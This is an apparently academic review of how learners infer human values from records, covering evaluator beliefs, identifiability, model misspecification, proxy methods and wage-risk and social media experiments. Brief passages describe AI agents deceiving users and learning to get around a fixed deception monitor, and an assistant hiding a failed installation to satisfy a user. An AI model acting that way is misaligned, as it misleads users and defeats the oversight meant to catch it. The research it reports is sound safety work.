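It is unrealistic to suppose that an evaluator has a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people instead judge work by a limited number of features, such as whether a program runs and whether it is secure. If *f* is how strongly each feature is really present, *f̂* is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and *w* is how much the evaluator values it, then

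$$\text{feedback} = \sum_j \hat f_j\, w_j, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_j f_j\, w_j$$

In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. One contains a security vulnerability, but the evaluator believes all four are secure. The weight the evaluator places on vulnerabilities is therefore always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the ratings. Any weight would fit the ratings equally well, so the learner might conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities.

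One more piece of code resolves this if the evaluator notices a vulnerability in it. Suppose the evaluator rates simple, secure code 1 and otherwise similar code with an obvious vulnerability −4. The weight on vulnerabilities must then be −5. The learner can apply this weight to the vulnerability the evaluator missed and correct that code's rating from 1 to −4. The learner's extra knowledge is an advantage here, provided the learner also knows what the evaluator overlooked.

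In general, the learner can recover the true values if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that people believe they see can produce every combination that can actually occur. Prior knowledge can reduce the variety of combinations needed. For example, knowing that people who like one feature dislike another to the same degree leaves one fewer unknown to estimate.

Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré prove that the learner could instead use a more general model, as long as it can represent everything that the true model of the person can, but a more general model may leave more ambiguity. They propose building one from the internal representations of large AI models, citing research that finds human-interpretable concepts in those representations. They didn't test this proposal.

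Another approach is to give the overseer more information, so that it has fewer mistaken beliefs for the learner to model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained AI agents alongside a monitor, a second model that sees the full record of the agent's actions and flags deception. A third model checks what the monitor flags, and the agent loses reward when the deception is confirmed. The monitor keeps learning during training, because agents learned to get around a fixed one. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, agents trained this way still deceived users in 6–9% of role-playing cases, but almost never used forbidden tools in two other tasks.

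Li and colleagues argue that methods based on people's beliefs require someone to specify the possible beliefs in advance, which is impractical for open-ended language. Their method requires a full record of the agent's behavior and a checker that is usually right. It also addresses a narrower problem, since a monitor can detect that an agent hid something but not how much people would have minded.

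### Actual and informed preferences

A learner that knows both what people believed and what they valued still has to decide whether to give them what they wanted based on those beliefs, or what they would have wanted if they had known the facts.

Existing methods already make this choice, often implicitly. When a system infers a reward function and then pursues it using its own knowledge, it aims at what people would choose if they were informed. The Lunar Lander software did this, since Reddy and colleagues define a player's intended action as the one the player would have taken with perfect knowledge of the game. When people see only part of the work, standard training on human feedback instead optimizes for the judgment they gave, including the part based on a mistake.

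One argument for informed preferences is that people mostly care about outcomes and choose actions to achieve them. The person outside the closed café wanted a drink, and would probably be glad to hear of another café nearby. The Lunar Lander players felt that the software carried out their intentions better when it changed their inputs.

Safety is another reason to judge an assistant by what the user would say after seeing everything. A system that aims only to satisfy people given what they believe can succeed by changing their beliefs. The assistant that hides a failed installation does well by that standard, since the user reads the log and is satisfied. Judging it by the user's fully informed opinion removes the benefit of hiding the failure.

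A learner that can attribute any choice to ignorance may stop treating people's choices as evidence against its own conclusions. If it decides that nobody who understood a drug's trials would take the drug, it may dismiss everyone who takes it as misinformed, including those who take it for its side effects. The learner may also be wrong about the trials. Following people's actual choices limits the damage from both mistakes.

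Information can change what people want as well as how they try to get it. The models in this section assume that values stay fixed while beliefs change, so each person has a single set of informed preferences. It is less clear that real people do. Someone choosing a detective novel might not want the same book if they knew how it ended, but that is no reason to recommend a different one. Some people would rather not know whether they carry a gene for an untreatable disease. What a person would want if informed may depend on which facts they learn and how they learn them.

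People may also care about making the decision themselves. A player who wanted to learn to land the spacecraft would have less reason to welcome software that corrected every mistake. In the study, agreement with "I improved over time" rose from 3.08 to 5.83 when the software was helping, although the software produced part of that improvement. Later approval is therefore weak evidence that a correction gave people what they wanted.

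The case for following informed preferences is strongest when the person's mistake is factual and their goal is clear. Even then, telling people is usually better than acting for them. If there is a 59% chance that a person wants coffee and a 41% chance that they want the walk, an assistant that silently redirected them to another café would spoil a walk 41% of the time, while a message that the café has closed would barely inconvenience a walker. But an evaluator who approves thousands of pieces of work can't be told every hidden detail, so the learner has to estimate what the evaluator would have said if they had known. Taking the evaluator's feedback at face value would reward systems for hiding their failures.

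## How far a learner can infer what the records omit

Records omit people's goals, options and beliefs, but a learner with enough data or intelligence might be able to infer them. A short forum post, *Problems with learning values from observation*, argues that watching people isn't enough to learn their values. In its example, happiness depends only on the level of a brain chemical called Utopamine, and people smile only when that level exceeds 3 parts per million. A value learner that tries to predict how happy people say they are will find that smiling goes with happiness, and may conclude that smiling partly causes it. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might try to make people smile.

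The learner in the post has data on Utopamine levels, so the mistake is less likely than the post suggests. Among people who smile, those with more Utopamine are still happier, so a learner that models this correctly will find that smiling adds nothing. The mistake returns if the measurements are poor. Suppose everyone's level is either high or low. People with high levels smile and report a happiness of 8, people with low levels don't smile and report 4, and the Utopamine meter is wrong a tenth of the time. Smiling then predicts happiness perfectly and the meter doesn't, so the learner attributes the whole four-point difference to smiling.

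One commenter on the post points out that correlations can reveal some causal structure. Suppose Utopamine causes both smiling and happiness, and each also varies for reasons of its own. Among people with the same Utopamine level, those who smile will be no happier than those who don't, which suggests that smiling has no direct effect on happiness. Three causal structures would still fit, although the commenter estimates two. Utopamine could cause both, smiling could raise Utopamine and so happiness, or happiness could raise Utopamine and so cause smiling. The commenter notes that timing might help to decide between them.

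This test requires a record of Utopamine. Without one, the learner has only a correlation between smiling and happiness, which fits any causal explanation of the two. The learner in the expert and novice example has the same problem because its log doesn't record expertise. More sessions would only make its estimate of the misleading 24-point gap more precise. A more capable model would also have this problem with the same log, although it may use more of the available information, as the larger language models did in the ImplicitRM experiments.

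Another reply is that favoring simple explanations might solve the problem, as it solves many others in machine learning. Much of the theory on inferring preferences addresses whether it would.

### Different beliefs, same choices

Even with no confounder, a choice can fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben each turn down a degree for a job worth 1 unit. Ana thinks the degree has an 80% chance of leading to a career she values at 1.2, so it is worth 0.96 to her. Ben thinks the chance is 20% but values the career at 4.8, so the degree is also worth 0.96 to him. Under noisily rational choice with β = 1, both would turn it down 51% of the time, so watching them repeat the decision wouldn't distinguish them. If both learned that the true chance was 80%, the degree would still be worth 0.96 to Ana, but its worth to Ben would rise to 3.84. A learner that assumed they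 already knew the true chance would conclude that Ben valued the career no more than Ana did.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, makes the general argument and applies it to a well-known experiment, the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. Players often offer half, which economists have taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers players who care only about their own payoff and players who care equally about both payoffs, each with three possible beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept. With $100 to divide, the best offers are:

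| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Selfish player | Fair-minded player |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for everything | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

Economists usually handle this by assuming that people know the true odds. Manski finds that implausible because a student estimating the value of a degree faces the same difficulties as the economists who study the question, and those economists disagree. The assumption can also lead to large errors. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings. A learner can infer beliefs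 and preferences together, as in the restaurant simulations, but it has to assume something about which combinations are likely.

### Values and irrationality

People also make mistakes that don't come from false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is what the person does in every situation, then

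$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner know π perfectly, so further observation can't teach it anything. It still can't determine *R*, because every reward function fits π with some planner. Three of the pairs that fit are absurd:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
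| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed script | 0 for everything |

Someone who takes the stairs every day may love stairs, may hate them and always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing at all.

A preference for simplicity doesn't exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A sensible pair matches human judgments about what the person wants and where they go wrong. A program can run that pair's planner on its reward function to get π, then build any pair in the table with a few more lines. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one. Reversing both parts of the sensible pair also gives the same behavior and adds almost nothing to the program's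 length, so the learner can't use simplicity to determine even whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

They also argue, less formally, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time, so they can't be determined from π alone. This argument matters because if the shortest program for a person's behavior did use their real values, a learner might find those values by examining the program, even if the official answer was one of the absurd pairs.

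People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that someone who groans after losing a chess game was trying to win. A learner would need some of these assumptions too, but the result doesn't show how many or how hard they are to specify.

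### Wrong values that predict well

A learner with good assumptions can still choose the wrong account of someone's values if it judges accounts by how well they predict behavior. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on the hundredth, where the right account could predict worse. Suppose that under one account the person enjoys boring work and has a 99% chance of doing it each day. That account gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.37%. Another account correctly identifies the goal but is wrong about when the person takes breaks, so it gives each day's action a probability of only 94%. The whole record then has a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.21%, so the learner chooses the first account.

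The longer the plan, the more small errors the correct theory can accumulate while the wrong one makes only one large error. Steinhardt and Evans argue that understanding the goal may not help a learner predict details, such as which parts of the work the person takes care over. They note that language researchers expected grammar to help predict text, but for years models that treated sentences as plain sequences of words did better than models that used grammatical structure.

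A single observation of a different kind can reverse the result, such as seeing the person take a shortcut to the goal when one appears. That choice has a 1% chance under the theory of enjoyment and a 94% chance under the theory of the goal. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions that depend closely on what the person values, but the learner would need some idea of those values to identify the right predictions.

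### Small errors in the model of the person

No learner will have a perfect model of how people act on their values, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. Work by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, suggests that it generally does, with one exception. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, they prove that someone can act almost exactly as the learner assumes and still lead it to infer a badly wrong reward function. But they have to construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

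They then prove a limit on the error for better-behaved cases. If θ* is the list of numbers that defines the true reward function and θ̃ is the learner's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here *D* is the average difference, measured by KL divergence, between the person's real behavior and the behavior the learner's model predicts. Halving *D* halves the limit on the squared error. The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. For instance, someone who switches from vanilla to chocolate as the reward for chocolate rises shouldn't switch back when it rises further. Many natural biases seem to meet the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

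Their experiments agree with the theory. On small maps, simulated people underestimated a 30% risk of moving in the wrong direction, or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged the engines or were still learning. The learner assumed they were all noisily rational, and its errors grew gradually with the size of the bias. The researchers also built a model of human play from 10 people's attempts at Lunar Lander. These players tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. As the learner's assumptions moved from near-perfect play towards this model, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

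Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for the standard models of behavior, an arbitrarily small error about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a reward function that ranks plans very differently from the true one. An error about how noisy people's choices are does not change the ranking, because it only rescales the reward.

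A small error about how much someone discounts future rewards can have a large effect. Suppose a reward function adds 950 units when a person enters a room and subtracts 1,000 when they leave one step later, like a loan and its repayment. If the person values the next step at 95% of the present one, the two amounts cancel. A learner that assumes 95% predicts the same behavior with or without this loan, so it can't determine whether the true reward function includes it. But if the person's true figure is 96%, the repayment counts as 960, and each visit to the room loses 10 units. That loss could outweigh everything else the person cares about. An even smaller error could do the same if the loan were larger.

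Skalse and Abate also criticize Hong and colleagues' measure of error. Two reward functions can be numerically close but opposed, as when one gives a plan 0.001 and the other gives it −0.001. But the papers differ mainly in what the learner knows beforehand. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits best, and each of their experiments had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so hidden loans could not arise. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. They suggest that ruling some out in advance could avoid their negative results, provided the true one is kept. Small errors are therefore tolerable when the learner already knows roughly what form a person's values take, which is easier to know for a narrow task like landing than for a person's life as a whole.

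### Varied environments and longer records

Seeing people in different situations can settle questions that more records of the same situation can't. If someone always drives home through a park, they may like the park or may just want the shortest route. If roadworks make the park route longer than another route and they still take it, they probably like the park.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when observing a second person in a different environment is enough to identify the reward function. A record of one noisily rational person doesn't determine how good each situation is for that person in the long run, which leaves one unknown per situation. Adding a second person with the same values in a different environment doubles the unknowns, but the same reward function must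 fit both people's behavior. With *n* situations, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the combined equations determine all but one of the 2*n* unknowns. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that can choose the environments needs only a small number of them.

A learner can't infer how much people value something they can't influence, no matter how many environments it observes them in. A farmer's choice of crops depends on the weather, but doesn't show whether the farmer enjoys sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that when a factor such as the weather changes regardless of what people do, a learner can't identify their full reward function from their behavior. This matters little for an assistant that can't change the weather either, but more for a system that can change things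 its users can't.

These results also assume that the learner knows how people turn values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd planners fit behavior in every environment, so observing more environments doesn't rule them out. If different people live in different environments, the learner also has to assume that they have the same values, and confounding can return if they don't.

Following the same person avoids that assumption. Steinhardt and Evans compare most online data to election polls, which survey different people each time. If a candidate gains two points, 2% of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6% may have switched to the candidate while 4% switched away. Similarly, snapshots of many people would show some studying and some starting new jobs, without showing that people study to get jobs. Companies such as Google and Facebook have long records of individuals,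 but those records mainly cover what people do online, so they might include a student's nightly reading of course notes but not the final exam.

Books and videos cover much more of life, but a learner has to work out what people are doing in them. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a film shows two pilots flying a plane. The film jumps forward in time, and an important action may be a nod or a slight movement of the controls. Better recognition software can solve these problems. But suppose someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. Labeling this as a chosen action depends on an assumption about how the pilot's values relate to behavior, and nothing in the film can test that assumption.

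### Clues to the hidden factor

Records often contain hints, called proxies, about what they omit. *Proximal* methods use these proxies to correct for a confounder that nobody measured. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui, 2020) starts from the observation that recorded facts are at best imperfect proxies for the real confounders.

Suppose the log of experts and novices also shows whether each user has a work email address and whether their earlier messages contain code. Each clue applies to 80% of experts and 20% of novices, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Comparing users with the same kind of address reduces the apparent preference for long answers only from 24 points to 20, because the address is an unreliable guide to expertise. Using the two clues together removes it:

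| Users who got long answers | Approve | Have code in earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| With a work address | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Without a work address | 64.6% | 61.5% |

The rows differ because about 97% of users in the top row are experts, compared with 69% in the bottom row, and experts approve 80% of long answers while novices approve 30%. Approval is about 0.83 points higher for each additional percentage point of users who have code in their messages. In the whole population, 50% of users have code in their messages, 28.4 points fewer than in the top row. If everyone got long answers, approval would be 78.6 − 0.83 × 28.4, or about 55%. The same calculation for short answers also gives 55%, so the learner finds the correct effect of zero without knowing who the experts are.

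The clues have to meet strict conditions. A work address must be related to approval only through expertise and the length of the answer. Code in earlier messages must not itself make the assistant give longer answers, though it easily might. The clues must also be informative, since the calculation divides by the difference between the rows. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, notes that existing methods become hard to use with many such clues, or proxies, and that methods that estimate the hidden factor directly stay biased if the estimate is wrong. Jung's alternative combines the proxies into a short summary that makes the groups comparable, without requiring the analyst to decide which role each proxy plays.

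A long record of one person may itself contain clues to what it omits. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) uses an expert's earlier situation as one of two proxies for a hidden influence on the expert's actions, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses past and present observations in a similar way.

Even without good clues to the missing facts, a learner may be able to estimate how much is missing. Benac and colleagues first infer the best reward function they can from the recorded facts alone. They then look for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the doctors' treatments look nearly optimal. In simulations, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information, and cases with different hidden circumstances could be told apart by their adjustments. The method can't recover the missing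 facts, and it assumes that the doctors acted well, so it would count a doctor's mistake as missing information.

### What language models can infer

Language models can interpret a record using outside knowledge, including a great deal about what people usually know and want. Recent models are often good at inferring beliefs when the text shows who saw what. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on full accounts of people doing household tasks or arranging meetings, in which each person had seen only some of the events. The models had to identify what each person believed, and in the scheduling task they also had to produce the best plan given one person's information.

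| | Beliefs correct, household | Beliefs correct, scheduling | Best plan for the person's beliefs, scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 92.8% | 81.0% |

In the household task, Claude was wrong about 35.7% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same because the person had learned nothing new, compared with 7.6% of those that should have changed. When the researchers pointed out which evidence each person had, Claude's overall accuracy rose to 92.3%.

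A value learner needs to infer what someone believed and predict what a person with those beliefs would do. If it gets the beliefs right but the prediction wrong, it will attribute the difference between predicted and actual behavior to the person's values. In the household task, five of the six models that Yin and colleagues tested always chose the right place to look for an object once they had the person's beliefs, and the sixth nearly always did. In an older result, the model in *Doing Things with Words* (2025) seldom chose actions that fitted the beliefs it had been given, but that task was different because it required the model to interpret what a speaker meant.

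Models can also infer how someone reasons from their actions alone. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played repeated games against computer opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned at different depths and did better than human participants. However, GPT-5 was given the payoffs, and therefore its opponent's goal, so it faced only the easier half of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, where the reward function is known and the planner is not. Inference from body language seems to be harder. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), agents built on image-processing models generally failed to interpret and act on each other's nonverbal signals.

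Models trained on human writing may also have learned many of the normative assumptions that people share. Such a model could infer that someone who walks to a closed café probably wanted coffee, without a programmer specifying this. It would presumably have learned common misjudgments too. General knowledge also can't replace facts about particular people. A language model might predict that experts like long answers more than novices do, and that an assistant gives experts more of them. That would be a reason to distrust the 24-point gap in the log, but correcting it would require data on how many experts there were and which answers they saw.

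## How large the errors are when checked against experiments

The 24-point gap between long and short answers comes from invented numbers, so it shows how an error can arise but not how large real errors are. To measure a real error, researchers need a second estimate of the same quantity, from an experiment or from an event that changed people's situations more or less at random. One question about values that governments need answered is how much money people want in return for a higher risk of death, and economists have several such estimates for it.

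### The value of a statistical life

If a dangerous job and a safe one are otherwise equally attractive, the dangerous one should have to pay more. Suppose workers earn $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and wages are 2% higher in jobs where one more worker in 10,000 dies each year. The extra pay is 40 cents an hour, or $800 a year. Ten thousand such workers together receive $8 million more a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. Economists call the $8 million the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small payments for small risks, not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

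To estimate the 2%, researchers fit an equation to records of wages. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, give the usual form:

$$\ln w_i = \alpha + \beta\, p_i + X_i \Gamma + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{VSL} = \beta \times \bar w \times h \times m$$

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *p* is the risk of dying at work, *X* is recorded facts such as education, and *ε* is everything else that affects pay. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is β multiplied by the average wage, the hours worked in a year and the number of workers over which the risk is expressed. In the example, that is 0.02 × 20 × 2,000 × 10,000.

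The estimate is correct only if the unrecorded influences on pay are unrelated to risk. Workers' ability is an obvious exception, because people who can earn more tend to give up some of that extra pay for a safer job. Suppose skilled workers earn $40 an hour in a safe job, unskilled workers earn $20, and everyone gets $1 more in a dangerous job. If 80% of the workers in safe jobs are skilled and 80% of those in dangerous jobs are unskilled, safe jobs pay $36 on average and dangerous ones $25. These averages suggest that danger lowers pay by $11 an hour, when it actually raises each worker's pay by $1.

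Actual wage data show the same pattern. *Risk without reward* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the most dangerous jobs pay very little, so any analysis starts with a strong negative link between pay and risk. Researchers then have to add controls until the link turns positive, and they may stop when the result looks right.

Ability can also bias the estimate upwards. People who are good at avoiding accidents may take dangerous, well-paid jobs because their own risk is lower than the official figure. Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2005), in *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that ignoring differences between workers made the estimate too high, which fits this explanation. If dangerous work is also noisy and dirty, part of the extra pay compensates for those conditions rather than the danger.

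The regression also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. If they think a job adds half as much risk as it does, and still want $800 a year to take it, they value the risk at $16 million per death, but the regression gives $8 million. Kniesner and Viscusi consider this a minor problem. They cite studies in which the results hardly changed when researchers used workers' own perceptions of danger, and in which chemical workers' estimates of their injury risk matched the industry's record. They also argue that wages depend mostly on the workers who are close to leaving, so not everyone has to understand the risk. But the evidence on injuries may not apply to deaths, because injuries are common enough for workers to notice, while the average risk of death in private industry is 1 in 25,000 a year.

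Published estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. Kniesner and Viscusi describe 1,025 estimates from 68 articles, with a median of $9.7 million. One in twenty was below −$1.7 million, which would mean that workers accept lower wages for more dangerous jobs, and one in twenty was above $35.7 million.

### Holding the worker fixed, then the job

Following the same workers over time is one way to correct for differences in ability. Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2012) did this in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, using better data on fatal accidents, and estimated values of $4 million to $10 million per statistical life. Correcting for lasting differences between workers affected the estimates more than any other correction, and the choice of method for doing so mattered less.

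But most people's risk changes only when they change jobs, and they don't change jobs at random. Someone who gets a lucky offer may move to a job that is both safer and better paid. In the data, pay then rises as risk falls, as if dangerous work paid no premium. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, used records of all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010 and found that the common ways of following workers made the downward bias worse. They addressed this by also allowing for unrecorded differences between workplaces. In a later review, *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023), Lavetti writes that across the field, following workers reduced the bias from ability but exposed other biases.

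Studying fishing in the Bering Sea is one way to avoid this problem. Lavetti (2011), in *Essays On The Estimation Of Prices In Implicit Markets*, collected data on Alaskan deckhands, whose risk of death changes with the weather and with fishing policy. The same person can therefore face different risks on the same boat, which holds both the worker and the workplace fixed. The field's usual methods give biased answers even in this setting. Schnier, Horrace and Felthoven (2009), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, used weather and policy changes to study Alaskan crab fishing and estimated the value of a statistical life at $4.0 million to $4.8 million, though people who choose that work may mind danger less than most.

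### Random safety inspections

The closest thing to an experiment is a series of random inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. From 1987 to 1997 it made surprise inspections of manufacturing plants in dangerous industries, choosing plants at random within each industry and state. Plants had to correct most violations within 30 days. Lee and Taylor (2017), in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job*, compared inspected plants with uninspected ones in a sample of about 65,300.

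After a plant's first inspection, deaths fell by about 1.3 a year per 10,000 production workers, roughly half the usual rate in those industries. Production workers' wages fell by about 2% relative to wages at uninspected plants. In one version of the analysis, wages fell by 20 cents an hour for each death avoided per 10,000 workers. Multiplying by 2,000 hours and 10,000 workers gives about $4 million per death avoided in 1997 dollars, or $5.7 million in 2016 dollars. Other versions gave up to $7.0 million, and counting benefits such as health insurance raised the figure to $9.4 million. The published version, *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* (Lee and Taylor, 2019), gives a range of $8 million to $10 million.

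Lee and Taylor then ran ordinary wage regressions on the same plants, ignoring the randomization. The table gives the results in millions of 2016 dollars.

| How the regression measured risk | No controls for industry or plant | Controls for broad industry | Controls for each plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the broad industry | 107.4 | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Average for the narrow industry | 13.8 | 5.2 | 0.05 |
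| Deaths at the plant itself | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The estimates from the inspections were $5.7 million to $7.0 million, based on wages alone. The regression estimates range from about 15 times that down to a few tens of thousands of dollars. Some are close, such as the $5.2 million in the middle, but the wage data would give a researcher no reason to prefer that one.

The bottom row is inaccurate even though it uses each plant's own deaths. The average plant has 32 production workers, and at the rate in the inspected industries it would have a death about once in 110 years. Its recorded risk is zero in nearly every year and enormous in the year of a death, so it is almost useless for measuring the danger its workers face. This error is unrelated to confounding, and here it distorted the results more than confounding did.

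The estimate from inspections is also imprecise and may be confounded. The 95% confidence interval around the $5.7 million runs from $1.8 million to $9.6 million. Inspections also cut production workers' output per hour by about 10%, and a less productive plant might pay less regardless of how its workers valued safety. Lee and Taylor checked the wages of office staff, who had little to gain from safer machines, and found no significant change, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the production workers'. They also had no plant-level data on routine non-fatal accidents. If inspections prevented those too, part of the 20-cent fall in wages reflects a lower risk of injury rather than death.

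Here are the main estimates side by side. They use dollars of different years, so small gaps mean little.

| Where the differences in risk came from | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|
| Different jobs (median of published estimates) | $9.7 million |
| The same workers over time | $4–10 million |
| Weather and policy in Alaskan crab fishing | $4.0–4.8 million |
| Random inspections, wages only | $5.7–7.0 million |
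| Random inspections, wages and benefits | $9.4 million |

Estimates from studies outside the labor market differ more. Kniesner and Viscusi cite one of $1.5 million, based on changes in speed limits, and another of $10.5 million, based on the price of cars with air bags.

Some critics doubt that dangerous work earns any wage premium. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* renewed the dispute in January 2026, and a commenter replied by citing Lee and Taylor's study, among others. The random inspections are good evidence that a premium exists in American manufacturing, but weaker evidence about its size.

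### From a wage premium to a person's values

Even if the true figure were exactly $7 million, it would be a poor guide to how much a particular worker wants to live, because the premium depends on how much money people have. Kniesner and Viscusi report that in the United States the value rises by roughly 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, so it is about one and a half times as high for someone with twice the income. A value learner that took the figure as a measure of how much people mind dying would infer that poor people mind it less, when they just have less money to give up for safety.

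Even when the risk is randomized, the premium still depends on who took the job. People who would have wanted far more money work elsewhere, and their wages don't reveal how much more they would have wanted. A worker whose only offers are dangerous may accept one for no premium, which is the choice set problem again.

### Time on social media that people would rather not spend

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much people overuse social media by their own standards, in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long participants spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, one randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time. Some participants, also chosen at random, got a feature that let them set daily limits on their future use, but they weren't paid for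 setting them.

Someone who already used these apps exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit they expected to reach. Yet over 12 weeks, people with the feature used the apps 22 minutes a day less than people without it, or 16%. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests the apps are habit-forming.

The 16% probably understates the problem, because people who don't foresee their own temptation will set loose limits or none. Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If so, someone who spends 100 minutes on social media would ideally spend 69, and a learner that assumes people want to spend all the time they do would overestimate the ideal time by 45%. The 16% comes directly from a randomized comparison,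 but the 31% also depends on the model, which treats the plans people make in advance as their real preferences.

People's own accounts are consistent with this. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) notes that social media and smartphones are among the activities where people most often report trouble with self-control. What Twitter users said about the political posts in their feeds also agrees with this.

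### Users who would pay for a platform to disappear

Self-control doesn't explain every gap between use and preference. A student with perfect self-control may still use TikTok because everyone else is on it and staying away means being left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this case in an experiment with American college students. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how the student would value a deactivation that also covered other students at their university. The answers could affect whether accounts were actually deactivated and what participants were paid, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

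| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | about $59 | about $47 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | about $28 | about $10 |

These are averages for users of each platform. The first row is the standard measure of what a product is worth to its users, and by that measure TikTok makes them $59 better off. By the measure in the second row, TikTok's existence makes them $28 worse off. More than half of TikTok users and nearly half of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the article published later, reports the same reversal, from positive welfare on the standard measure to negative welfare once harm to non-users is included.

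The standard measure correctly shows that students prefer having TikTok to being the only one without it. The error comes from applying that preference to the choice between a world with TikTok and one without, which no student ever faces and no log can contain. A recommender system that learned from usage would treat these students as wanting more TikTok.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Students were valuing a month they had never experienced, in which their friends might have moved to another app. College students are also unusually likely to share one social circle, so older users may feel less trapped.

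### Links that friends share on Facebook

None of these cases shows how much an error could shrink with better records, because none tests many kinds of record against the same experiment. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) ran such a test on Facebook in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. They measured whether seeing a friend share a link makes a person more likely to share it too. They measured influence on behavior, not values, and did not ask users whether they liked the links or were glad to have shared them. But friends have similar interests, so a person may share a link for the same reason the friend did, and any system that learns values from behavior will face this kind of confounding.

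In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' posts about a link from a small, random share of the users who would otherwise have seen them. Users who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users from whom the post was hidden. Seeing the post therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

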